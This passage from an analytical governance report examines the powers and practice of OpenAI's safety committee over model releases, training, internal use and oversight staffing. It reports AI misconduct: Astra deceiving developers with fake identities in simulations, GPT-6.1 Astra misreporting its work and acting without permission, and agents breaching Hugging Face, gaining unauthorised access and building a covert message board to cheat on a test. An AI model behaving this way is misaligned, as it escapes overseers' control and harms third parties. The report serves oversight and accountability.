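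Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* mentions the committee. The committee very likely reviewed Astra, given its past practice and the importance of the release, but these accounts don't establish whether it approved the model, asked for changes or caused any of the August delay. Paragraph 11 lets the committee require measures like the limits on cyber access, but those limits could have been the committee's idea or management's.

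OpenAI's silence is a little surprising. In September 2024 it publicized the committee's review of o1. Astra was a much riskier model, and it would have been reassuring to hear that an independent committee had cleared it. OpenAI may now treat the committee's work as confidential.

Within weeks, on 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute published the results of simulations in which Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). For example, the model created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to realize that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had stated were real. If the committee can restrict a model after release, a finding like this might lead it to do so.

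On 29 September, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Dots involve no new model, but paragraph 11 covers AI systems as well as models, so the committee could have required safeguards for them or halted their release. In November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work. The committee's role in either release isn't publicly known.

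### Why there is no known veto

The committee is not publicly known to have permanently refused a release. The closest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. The company cancelled the launch on 28 September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

The cancellation seems to have come from within the company. Zeff (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Jackson described the decision as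 "seemingly unilateral". The committee may have been involved privately, and Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* had already reported that Christiano, a specialist in these problems, was joining the committee.

The Preparedness Framework tracks three capabilities, and neither deception nor exceeding a task's scope is among them. In this case management itself seems to have accepted the principle behind the last part of paragraph 11, that a model can be unfit for release for reasons the thresholds don't cover.

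One explanation for the lack of a veto is that managers fix or drop a model before the final review if they expect the committee to object to it. Kolter's account of delays without pushback fits this explanation well. So does the company's caution in August and September 2026, although it had many other reasons to be careful by then, including the recent security incident.

The other explanation is that the committee is reluctant to refuse. Asking for more data is easy because it doesn't require anyone to conclude that management is wrong. Permanently blocking a flagship product would be a much bigger step for part-time directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board. If so, the company didn't push back because the committee never asked it to give up much. Astra fits this explanation somewhat better, since the model came out with known weaknesses in monitoring and before an outside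 evaluation was finished. But the committee may have looked at the same evidence and sincerely agreed with management.

There is also little reason to expect a permanent veto from a committee like this, because developers rarely abandon a model completely. According to Jackson, OpenAI plans to use the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra for future versions of GPT-6, so even this cancellation is partly a long delay. If the committee refused a model, the company would probably retrain it and resubmit it a few months later under a new version number. The lack of permanent refusals is therefore only weak evidence that the committee is timid.

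The testimony is evidence that the committee has real influence over release timing when the company is willing to cooperate. But if there was no pushback, then at least until May 2026 the committee had never had to overcome management's opposition over a release. A better test would be a case where leadership wanted to launch, the committee refused, and the delay was expensive.

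## Oversight before release and the Hugging Face incident

Every known use of the committee's power came when OpenAI wanted to launch a finished model. But a model can do serious damage earlier. OpenAI's staff train it, test its most dangerous abilities with some safeguards switched off, and may use it in their own work long before any customer does. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing these tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it would probably never have reached the committee's final review.

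### Whether the committee can stop training or testing

The September 2024 consent makes the committee responsible for overseeing safety practices in "model development and deployment". Development includes training and testing on any ordinary reading, so the committee can clearly review both. Its authority to stop either is less clear, because halting a release is the only severe measure named in the California memorandum.

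On a broad reading, the committee can refuse any training run, test or internal use that it considers unsafe. The approval right covers the company's actions on safety and security, including those during development if the right has the same scope as the consent. Paragraph 11 also lets the committee require mitigation measures, which in the ordinary sense include pausing a dangerous test. The word "deployment" supports this reading too, because OpenAI also uses it for models that only its own staff can use. *Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI document, treats "internal deployment" as a separate stage, and Not For Private Gain notes that the Preparedness Framework also applies to internally deployed models.

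On a narrow reading, the committee can review how OpenAI trains and tests its models, but the only thing it can block is a release. Paragraph 11 supports this reading, since even the risk thresholds it allows the committee to override are thresholds for release. Past practice, which the approval right is supposed to match, supports it too. The authority OpenAI announced in September 2024 was to delay launches, and the delays Kolter described in court were apparently also to launches. The committee isn't publicly known to have ever stopped a training run.

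The broad reading seems to fit the wording better, although the narrow one fits the known practice better. The unpublished contract might show which is correct, but without it the company could make a reasonable case for either.

The choice of reading matters less for a model that the company wants to release. The committee could refuse to clear the model until it was satisfied with how the company had trained and tested it, so the company would have good reason to listen to the committee months before launch. But the threat of a delayed launch wouldn't immediately stop an unsafe test, and it would give the committee no leverage over a model that the company doesn't plan to release.

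### From the first warnings to the attack

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several new research models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. The models worked as *agents*, meaning they used software tools to take actions over many steps. Each agent was supposed to work in its own isolated environment, often without internet access or contact with other agents.

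On 12 May, an agent missing a file asked other agents for it by leaving a note in an internal service that many of them shared. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating a message board that nobody at OpenAI had intended. By 26 May, some agents also had internet access that they weren't supposed to have. An internal team noticed both problems around that time, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

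A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, and worked out that the agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service. Responders found the next day that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The later rebuild happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

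OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders in charge of the July response didn't know the message board existed. Others at OpenAI already had the information these leaders needed. One team had seen signs of the board in May, and responders had identified it only eight days before.

The agents got into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They were looking for ways to cheat on ExploitGym and had inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. An outside investigation found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

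Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were behind it, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI's own monitoring didn't raise an alert until 19 July, by which time agents had also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The company began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July, a week after the main attack ended, it worked out that its models were responsible and told Hugging Face. It disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

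Anthropic and Meta have also had models break into other organizations' systems. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious, partly because the behavior also appeared in training. OpenAI's own review found that unauthorized communication and complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced the cheating. A committee that looked at models only before launch would have reached this problem months late.

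### The committee's part in the response

According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI said in its first public statement on the incident, on 21 July, that the committee would oversee the investigation. As of September 2026, little else was public about the committee's role, including whether anyone had told it about the agents' behavior in May, the decision of 27 June or the compromise that responders found on 5 July. There may have been other incidents to report to the committee, because Not For Private Gain also quotes an OpenAI employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

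The committee probably learned of the attack on Hugging Face around the time that management did. The warnings did not spread far inside the company, and if the leaders handling the July outage hadn't understood what the agents were doing, they could hardly have briefed a committee of outside directors about it.

This would be a decent excuse for the committee not stepping in on 27 June or 7 July. It's a weaker excuse for the gaps in the company's procedures, since the committee's clearest duty is to review "processes and practices". Before the incident, OpenAI used automated monitors to read models' reasoning in many of its training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The committee might have found the gap if it had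 asked which activities had no monitoring, though OpenAI's full-time specialists knew far more about these systems and still left the gap open.

"Oversight" of the investigation could mean that the committee set its scope, questioned the staff involved and insisted on seeing the raw evidence, or only that it received a couple of briefings. OpenAI says that it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings and worked with two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, on a separate assessment. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI's summary of what went wrong, doesn't mention the committee.

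The outside assessment doesn't fill this gap, because it wasn't meant to judge whether managers should have stopped the tests. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices trying to understand how the agents had behaved, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could explain a lot about why the agents cheated. Greenblatt (2026) says OpenAI defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's web version of the report gives 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the sighting in May or the days when OpenAI hadn't yet recognized its own models.

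That leaves OpenAI's account as the main evidence on management's decisions. The company conceded in August that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and it was still reviewing its procedures for handling such incidents. If the committee's oversight made a difference, it was probably in that review, which is the part outsiders know least about.

OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A committee of part-time directors can't take part in decisions made that quickly. It could insist on hearing about every serious alert within a day, or on approving any restart after a major breach, but the published summary of the new rules doesn't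 give it either role.

### The pause in August and the restart

After the incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

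OpenAI had another reason to slow down besides the incident. Astra, which hadn't been involved in the attack, seemed as though it might be Critical in cybersecurity, and the Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing development of such a model until it had better safeguards. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident had underscored the urgency. So management was at least partly following an existing policy, and the committee need not have forced it to slow down.

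The largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. On 1 September, OpenAI disclosed in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. OpenAI didn't say who had approved the restart or who had checked that the run met the new requirements.

OpenAI described these steps in three posts between 18 August and 1 September, none of which mentioned the committee. On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He was probably contrasting OpenAI with its competitors, not with its own committee, but he did present the slowdown as the company's choice. The committee may still have pushed for it in private. It was overseeing the investigation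 at the time, and according to Kolter, the company had been willing to accept its requests.

An approval right matters more for a restart than for a pause. When management pauses a training run on its own, the committee has nothing to refuse. Restarting the run has obvious safety implications, so on the broad reading the committee should be able to block it.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it, as far as is known | Committee's power on the broad reading |
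| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | Let the ExploitGym test continue | On-call response staff | It could set rules in advance, but the decision was too quick for approval |
| 7 July | Resume cybersecurity tests after the compromise | Not disclosed | It could refuse |
| 19 July | Start stopping ExploitGym runs | OpenAI's staff, during the security response | Its approval isn't needed to stop a test |
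| After the incident | Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks | The company, with no individual or body named | It could require a pause if management didn't order one |
| 28 August | Restart the largest planned training run | The company, with no individual or body named | It could refuse |

The decision of 7 July is the most instructive, because the agents were back on the internet a day later. On the narrow reading, the company did not have to ask the committee anything before resuming. If it had needed the committee's approval, the members would probably not have spotted the remaining software flaws, but they might well have asked what the agents had been doing for the previous two months. Someone preparing an answer might then have connected the July outage with the sightings in May and June.

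A revised Preparedness Framework could give the committee more influence here, whichever reading is right. OpenAI plans to extend the framework's safeguards to cover training as well as deployment. In 2024 it made the committee responsible for approving a new safety framework. If the committee must also approve this revision, it could make its own review a condition of resuming work after an incident. That condition would be a much firmer basis for oversight than an argument about the word "development".

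### Outside assessors and their route to the committee

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work inside the company. The first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These are the stages where the committee's authority is least certain.

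Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, including during internal use. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.

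Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes how Transluce can bring disputes with OpenAI over access, redactions or other conditions to the committee. Transluce first goes to its contact at the company, then can escalate the dispute to OpenAI's executives and the committee. If that isn't enough, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, while OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed from the public version.

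Transluce doesn't say whether the committee can settle a dispute. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and the published terms don't oblige it to reverse a refusal if the committee sides with the assessors. The committee could try to require the access as a mitigation measure under paragraph 11, but that would be a broad reading of "mitigation measure". The risk of embarrassment may influence OpenAI more, since Transluce can publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI's announcement has a section on oversight and dispute resolution for the whole program, so the other three organizations may also be able to take disputes to the committee, though the details could differ.

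The direct route is valuable because it doesn't depend on management passing anything on. In the months before the Hugging Face attack, warnings stalled inside the company. An outsider who noticed the same signs could now take them straight to the committee. However, the dispute procedure covers the conditions of the assessment, and it isn't clear that an assessor could use it to report an urgent danger.

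The assessors' reports are also limited by what they are allowed to see. Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", but several researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) or wrote publicly that the program falls well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation.

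Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and the company later fired him. He called Altman's promise an "overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce acknowledges that its access isn't comparable to an employee's and hopes for broader access in a follow-up in early 2027.

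Informal conversations with staff would have been useful in June 2026, when several people at OpenAI knew about the message board but the leaders who needed to know did not. An assessor limited to approved contacts and selected records might also have missed it, and the committee would then have received an unredacted report that omitted the most important fact.

### Models that stay inside the company

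The committee's authority before release matters most for models that OpenAI doesn't plan to release. It already had several such models in training in May and June 2026, and it would gain more from keeping them to itself as they became more capable.

Keeping a model in-house reduces the risk of misuse, because far fewer people can use it and criminals can't ask it for help with a cyberattack. But it doesn't protect against a model that acts on its own, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one. Internal models may also run with weaker safeguards. In ExploitGym tests, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

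On the narrow reading, the committee would have very little power over such a model. It could review the company's practices, but it would have no release to block because the company would never ask for one. Halting a release could even make matters worse if the company then used the model more in its own research, where the committee couldn't block anything.

California's SB 53 wouldn't necessarily fill the gap, because it holds the company to the Frontier Governance Framework, which mostly covers external deployment. OpenAI extends that framework to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. The behavior in July would arguably qualify, but a company can apply the exception only after it notices such behavior.

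The broad reading is more plausible for internal use than for training, because OpenAI calls internal use a form of deployment. Giving thousands of employees or automated agents access to a new model looks a lot like a launch, and the committee could reasonably ask to review it as one. OpenAI isn't publicly known to have submitted an internal deployment for the committee's approval.

Outsiders will have trouble finding out whether this changes. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but its agreement doesn't let it publish results about such models. The unredacted findings go to the committee, whose members may be the only people outside the company's management and its assessors to read them. If those findings were alarming, the committee would need the power to act on them even though there would be no release to halt.

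## The chair's observer seat, information and staff

Paragraph 10 of the California memorandum gives the committee's chair an observer seat at the company's board meetings, which is the committee's permanent source of information. Outside assessors can now also tell the committee some of what happens inside the company, but their program only began in November 2026.

Paragraph 10 requires any chair to be a director of the foundation and not of the company. So if Kolter stepped down, a committee member who sits on both boards, such as D'Angelo, would have to leave the company's board before taking over.

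This means the chair owes no duty to the company's stockholders, but on its own it would also exclude him from the meetings where the company's directors discuss upcoming models. The memorandum therefore gives him "full observation rights" at all meetings of the company's board and its committees. According to the terms recorded by the California Attorney General, he also receives everything the company regularly shares with its board, plus anything else it shares with the board about AI safety and security.

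The company can still withhold one-off papers on other subjects. Suppose management sends the board a memo warning that a large customer will leave if a launch slips by a month. The memo isn't a regular report, and the company could say it's about sales, but the chair would learn a lot from it about the pressure to release the model. He could still hear about it at the board meeting if the directors discuss it there rather than privately beforehand.

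How much information the chair gets also depends on how much the company's directors ask for. He is entitled to what they get, whether that is two slides or a detailed safety report every month.

### What a board observer can and can't do

Board observers are common at American companies that have raised venture capital. An investor whose stake is too small for a board seat, or who doesn't want a director's legal responsibilities, may negotiate the right to send someone to listen to board meetings. The observer's rights come almost entirely from the investor's contract with the company.

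Observers can't vote, don't count toward a quorum, and generally owe the company no fiduciary duties. In a 2019 case about Tibet Pharmaceuticals, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware refused to treat two observers as equivalent to directors under securities law, partly because they couldn't vote and were loyal to the firm that had sent them.

| | Company director | Typical observer | Committee's chair |
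| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote | Yes | No | No |
| Duties | To the company, under its special rules on safety | Mostly to whoever sent the observer | To the foundation, the mission and the public |
| Meetings | The board's, and those of committees the director serves on | Those in the contract, usually with exceptions | All board and committee meetings, with no stated exceptions |
| Information | A legal right to inspect the company's records for board purposes | What the contract promises | What the company regularly gives its board, plus other safety and security information it gives the board |

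The last row matters most for the committee. A director who suspects a problem can demand the underlying records, and a Delaware court can enforce the demand. Paragraph 10 entitles the chair, Kolter, only to what the board receives. He can ask for more as chair of the committee, and he has testified that the committee does this, but getting it depends on the committee's authority and the company's cooperation.

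Observer agreements commonly let the company exclude the observer when trade secrets come up or when the observer's sponsor has a conflict of interest. They usually also let it exclude the observer from discussions of legal advice, because a company that shares its lawyers' advice with an outsider can lose the right to keep that advice confidential in court, and an observer might count as an outsider.

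The memorandum contains none of these exceptions. "Full" rights to attend "all" meetings most naturally mean that the company can't exclude the chair just because a discussion is sensitive. But they don't give the chair a vote or settle the problem with legal advice. Courts often let a parent and its subsidiary share confidential advice when their interests are aligned, so the company could probably let Kolter hear most of it.

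That reasoning fails when the foundation and the company disagree. If the committee refused to clear a model, for example, the company's directors might meet their lawyers to ask whether they could launch it anyway. Kolter would have a good textual argument for attending that meeting, but the lawyers would have a practical reason to exclude him, since the foundation might soon sue the company.

The directors can also act by written consent, without holding a meeting that the chair could observe. The chair should still receive any safety papers that go with the consent, but paragraph 10 has no deadline for sending them, so he could get them after the directors have signed.

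There is little public evidence of how the seat works in practice. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "presumed compliant" with paragraph 10 because Kolter is still the chair and "presumably has observation rights". According to the OpenAI Foundation, committee member Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the company's board, although the memorandum guarantees this access only to the chair.

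### Problems that never reach the board

Paragraph 10 doesn't oblige management to tell the company's board anything. If an engineer's warning stops with a team leader, neither the directors nor the chair hears it. Telling Altman may not be enough either. He is a director as well as chief executive, but a private conversation with one director may not count as information "shared with the PBC Board". In the summer of 2026, the early warnings about OpenAI's agents didn't even reach all the leaders handling the response, so seeing everything the board saw might not have helped Kolter much.

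Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to their attention. After a deadly listeria outbreak, a stockholder sued the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell. According to the complaint, managers had known of positive tests for the bacteria, while the board had no regular process for discussing food safety. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead.

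Model safety is presumably as central to OpenAI as food safety is to an ice cream maker. But the legal standard is low. Directors are liable only if they act in bad faith, and even a company with a reporting system can miss an important report. OpenAI had security alerts and staff to respond to them in June 2026.

The committee can also get information from the briefings that OpenAI promised it in 2024 and from Transluce, which has the right to approach the committee directly. Members who are also company directors can use their own rights to inspect records. These sources help, but management prepares the briefings, the directors have to know which records to ask for, and Transluce sees only what its agreement allows.

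Employees could fill many of the gaps. US law requires a listed company's audit committee to have a procedure for employees to raise accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously. The memorandum requires no such procedure for safety concerns, and it gives OpenAI's staff no right to contact the committee.

### The letter from three fired researchers

In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired wrote to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. The Wall Street Journal had reported the firings on 1 October, and the researchers published their letter on 8 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The letter refers to "this email thread", so they had probably also emailed it to the recipients.

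In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni deny acting outside the norms of their jobs. Each had a different explanation:

- Korbak had dealt with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says that OpenAI was still developing its policies for such work as the investigation went on, and that he tried to follow them as they then stood.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
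- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked OpenAI to remove it when she no longer needed it, which the IT staff failed to do. When she later opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

They also deny leaking information for a press article about a supposed new model design that would be harder to monitor, and say the article undermined their own work. They mention a rumor about a "board-level memo", which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

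OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It didn't detail what each of them had done. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) recounts early reports suggesting that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

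It's hard to tell from outside who is right, because OpenAI's explanation is too general to test against the researchers' account. A company working on dangerous models needs to enforce its confidentiality rules, and someone can share too much in good faith, especially while the rules are changing. The researchers also have an obvious stake in their own version.

The committee is in a better position to find out. It was overseeing the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak's alleged offense concerned how he communicated with an investigator, so the committee had good reason to ask for the company's findings. It isn't publicly known whether the committee asked for them or replied to the letter.

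The three mostly asked that OpenAI keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and state clearly how employees may work with external safety groups. They also wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

If that's true, the committee has a problem even if the firings were justified. None of OpenAI's stated reasons involves going to the committee, so the firings don't show that doing so is forbidden. But an employee who doesn't know exactly why three colleagues were fired might well decide not to risk it. OpenAI could easily assure staff in writing that they can take safety concerns to the committee.

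### The Support and Services Agreement

The committee would depend less on what others choose to tell it if it had its own staff to look around inside the company. The best basis for such staff is paragraph 13 of the memorandum, which requires the company to give the foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs to support its mission. These include the company's models, advanced research and employees. The details are in a contract between the two, the Support and Services Agreement, which the company can't end without the foundation's written consent.

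If the foundation and the company disagree about what the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides. Suppose the committee wants three independent researchers to spend a month testing a model and interviewing the people who trained it, and management objects that its staff are too busy to help. If the foundation's board decides that the request is reasonable, the company has to comply. The company could probably insist on confidentiality, because any access to research and intellectual property must preserve its value, but this wouldn't justify refusing access altogether.

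However, the right belongs to the foundation, and paragraph 13 doesn't mention the committee. The committee therefore can't decide a dispute and has to persuade the foundation's board. Most of that board's members also sit on the board of the company that would have to provide the researchers.

The company could also argue that paragraph 13 is mainly about charity, since the listed resources include "operational and programmatic support". That argument seems weak, because overseeing the company trying to build AGI is surely part of the foundation's mission.

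Under paragraph 13, the company only has to provide what the foundation reasonably requires, and the foundation isn't publicly known to have asked for staff to oversee the company. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the paragraph, largely because the foundation seems to have no such staff. If the foundation never asked for them, the company may well have complied, and the fault would lie with the foundation's board.

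The agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't see whether it has a section on oversight. The memorandum requires OpenAI to send California's attorney general a copy of the contract on the committee's approval right, but not of this agreement.

Borrowing the company's employees also carries some risk. They might know where the problems are, but they would return to their old managers afterward, so they might not want to write a damning report. The foundation would probably do better to hire its own staff and use paragraph 13 to get them access.

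### Who does the committee's work

The committee's members are part-time directors. In its November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain argued that they could not realistically oversee a company with thousands of employees by themselves, and that the committee needed full-time staff and consulting experts to avoid becoming a "rubber stamp". By comparison, US law lets a listed company's audit committee hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense.

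For almost five months after the recapitalization, the foundation had no full-time employees. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) announced its first hires on 24 March. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba would lead work on AI resilience, Jacob Trefethen would lead life sciences, and Anna Makanju, previously an OpenAI vice president, would run a program for civil society and philanthropy. The other two hires were a chief financial officer and a director of operations. Zaremba has the background to help the committee, but Taylor described his job as running a program rather than overseeing the company.

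Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the foundation similarly in *Musk v. Altman* in May. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it didn't, according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety".

Not For Private Gain objects that this ignores the foundation's role in overseeing safety. Taylor was answering a question about research staff, and the foundation doesn't need a research lab to supervise one. But in a trial about whether the nonprofit still mattered, it would have been natural for him to mention that a foundation committee can stop the company from releasing a model.

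By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that anyone at the foundation worked full time on overseeing the company. The committee may still have help from consultants whom OpenAI hasn't announced, or from company employees who prepare its papers and follow up on its questions. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose the committee's funding, staff and access to technology, with specific numbers.

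OpenAI can reasonably say that the OpenAI Foundation is new and still growing. In a recruitment post from summer 2026, the foundation described its team as "still small" and said it was hiring for more than 20 roles. When Christiano joined, Taylor said that his technical judgment and government experience would strengthen the committee's work. The committee can also draw on the company's specialists, who know the models better than a small outside staff could. The data requests that Kolter described in court suggest that the committee can get useful work from them.

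The committee has to know what information to ask for. A full-time staff member could read raw test results, talk to researchers between meetings and notice that a monitor wasn't running on some of the tests. A director who sees a summary before a launch is much less likely to notice this, even if they are an expert.

The OpenAI Foundation doesn't seem to have filled the gap since September. In late November, its careers page listed openings in grantmaking, finance, communications and its various programs, but none for overseeing the company. The news items the foundation posted after Christiano's appointment were about programs such as public health data and forecasts for small farmers. The foundation had been looking for an executive director since at least March and had not publicly announced one.

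One of the openings, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, calls for "deep technical fluency" in how developers evaluate and audit frontier models and pays $220,000 to $300,000. The committee could make good use of someone with those skills, but the job is to give out grants.

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Fifteen people at the top of that salary range would cost $4.5 million a year, less than 0.5% of the $1 billion that Taylor said the foundation expected to invest in the year from March 2026. The foundation could easily afford experienced researchers from leading AI companies, even if they cost several times as much.

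## The duty of company directors to consider only the mission on safety

With so little staff, the committee has to leave most safety matters to the company's own directors and managers. Paragraph 8 of the California memorandum requires the directors to consider only the mission, not profit, in these decisions.

### What the statute normally requires

Section 365 of the Delaware Code's subchapter on public benefit corporations gives directors no formula for balancing stockholders' returns, the interests of affected people and the stated public benefit. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), points out that directors could give each a third of the weight, or give returns 20 percent and the other two 40 percent each. They could presumably also give returns most of the weight.

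A director's decision about this balance satisfies their duties to the company and its stockholders if they are informed and have no conflict of interest, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision. This rule protects directors about equally well whether they neglect profit or the public benefit. The people who are supposed to benefit can't sue under the statute, because it gives directors no duty to them.

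### The provision in OpenAI's certificate

The company filed its certificate of incorporation on 28 October 2025. Article III, as quoted by Fried and Reiter, sets out the mission and provides that on safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise, the board "must solely consider the Mission". Directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The condition that Delaware's attorney general announced (Delaware News, 2025) also covers issues related to OpenAI's technology, which makes it harder to argue that the duty ends once a customer has the model.

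The exclusion of "any other interest" means a director can't support a launch because employees hope to sell their shares at a better price or because a supplier is counting on the business. The foundation's financial interest shouldn't count either, since the foundation is a stockholder. A director might reply that the foundation's money pays for health research, which serves the mission, but the provision seems meant to exclude that kind of argument.

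According to the California Attorney General, the provision is consistent with section 141(a), which allows a certificate to limit the board's authority. The duty is much stronger in the certificate than it would be in an internal policy, which the board could repeal at its next meeting. The company needs the foundation's written approval to amend Article III for as long as the foundation holds the Class N shares.

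Article III may conflict with the statute, because the statute requires directors to balance three interests and Article III requires them to ignore two of them. The drafters seem to have anticipated this, because Article III has the board follow the mission-only rule "having considered the appropriate balance" of the three. This wording can be read to mean that the company struck the balance once, in advance, for all safety and security issues. A court would probably accept that, since directors could lawfully give the mission overwhelming weight in each decision anyway.

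### A four-week delay under three sets of rules

Suppose a company is about to launch a new model when its testers find a way around one of the safeguards against cyberattacks. A fix would take four weeks and cost the company $500 million in profit. The testers think there is a 2 percent chance that someone will use the unfixed model in a major attack on hospitals, and that the fix would cut this to 0.5 percent. An attack would do $20 billion of harm to the public and cost the company $5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. (Real estimates would be far less precise.)

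The fix lowers the chance of an attack by 1.5 percentage points. On average, this saves the public $300 million and the company $75 million.

| Type of company | What the directors may count | The comparison | What they may decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary corporation | The company's long-term value, including any damage an attack would do to it | A cost of $500 million against a saving of $75 million | Launching is easy to justify, though they could delay if they thought an attack might ruin the business |
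| Standard public benefit corporation | Stockholders' returns, affected people and the public benefit | $500 million against $375 million, or against $675 million if harm to the public counts double | Either |
| OpenAI Group | Only the mission | $300 million of expected harm to the public, with nothing on the other side so far | Delay, unless the delay itself would set back the mission |

In a standard public benefit corporation, a launch would become the obvious choice if not launching cost stockholders enough. OpenAI's directors must disregard that cost on safety questions, whether it is $500 million or $5 billion.

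### How the duty supports the committee

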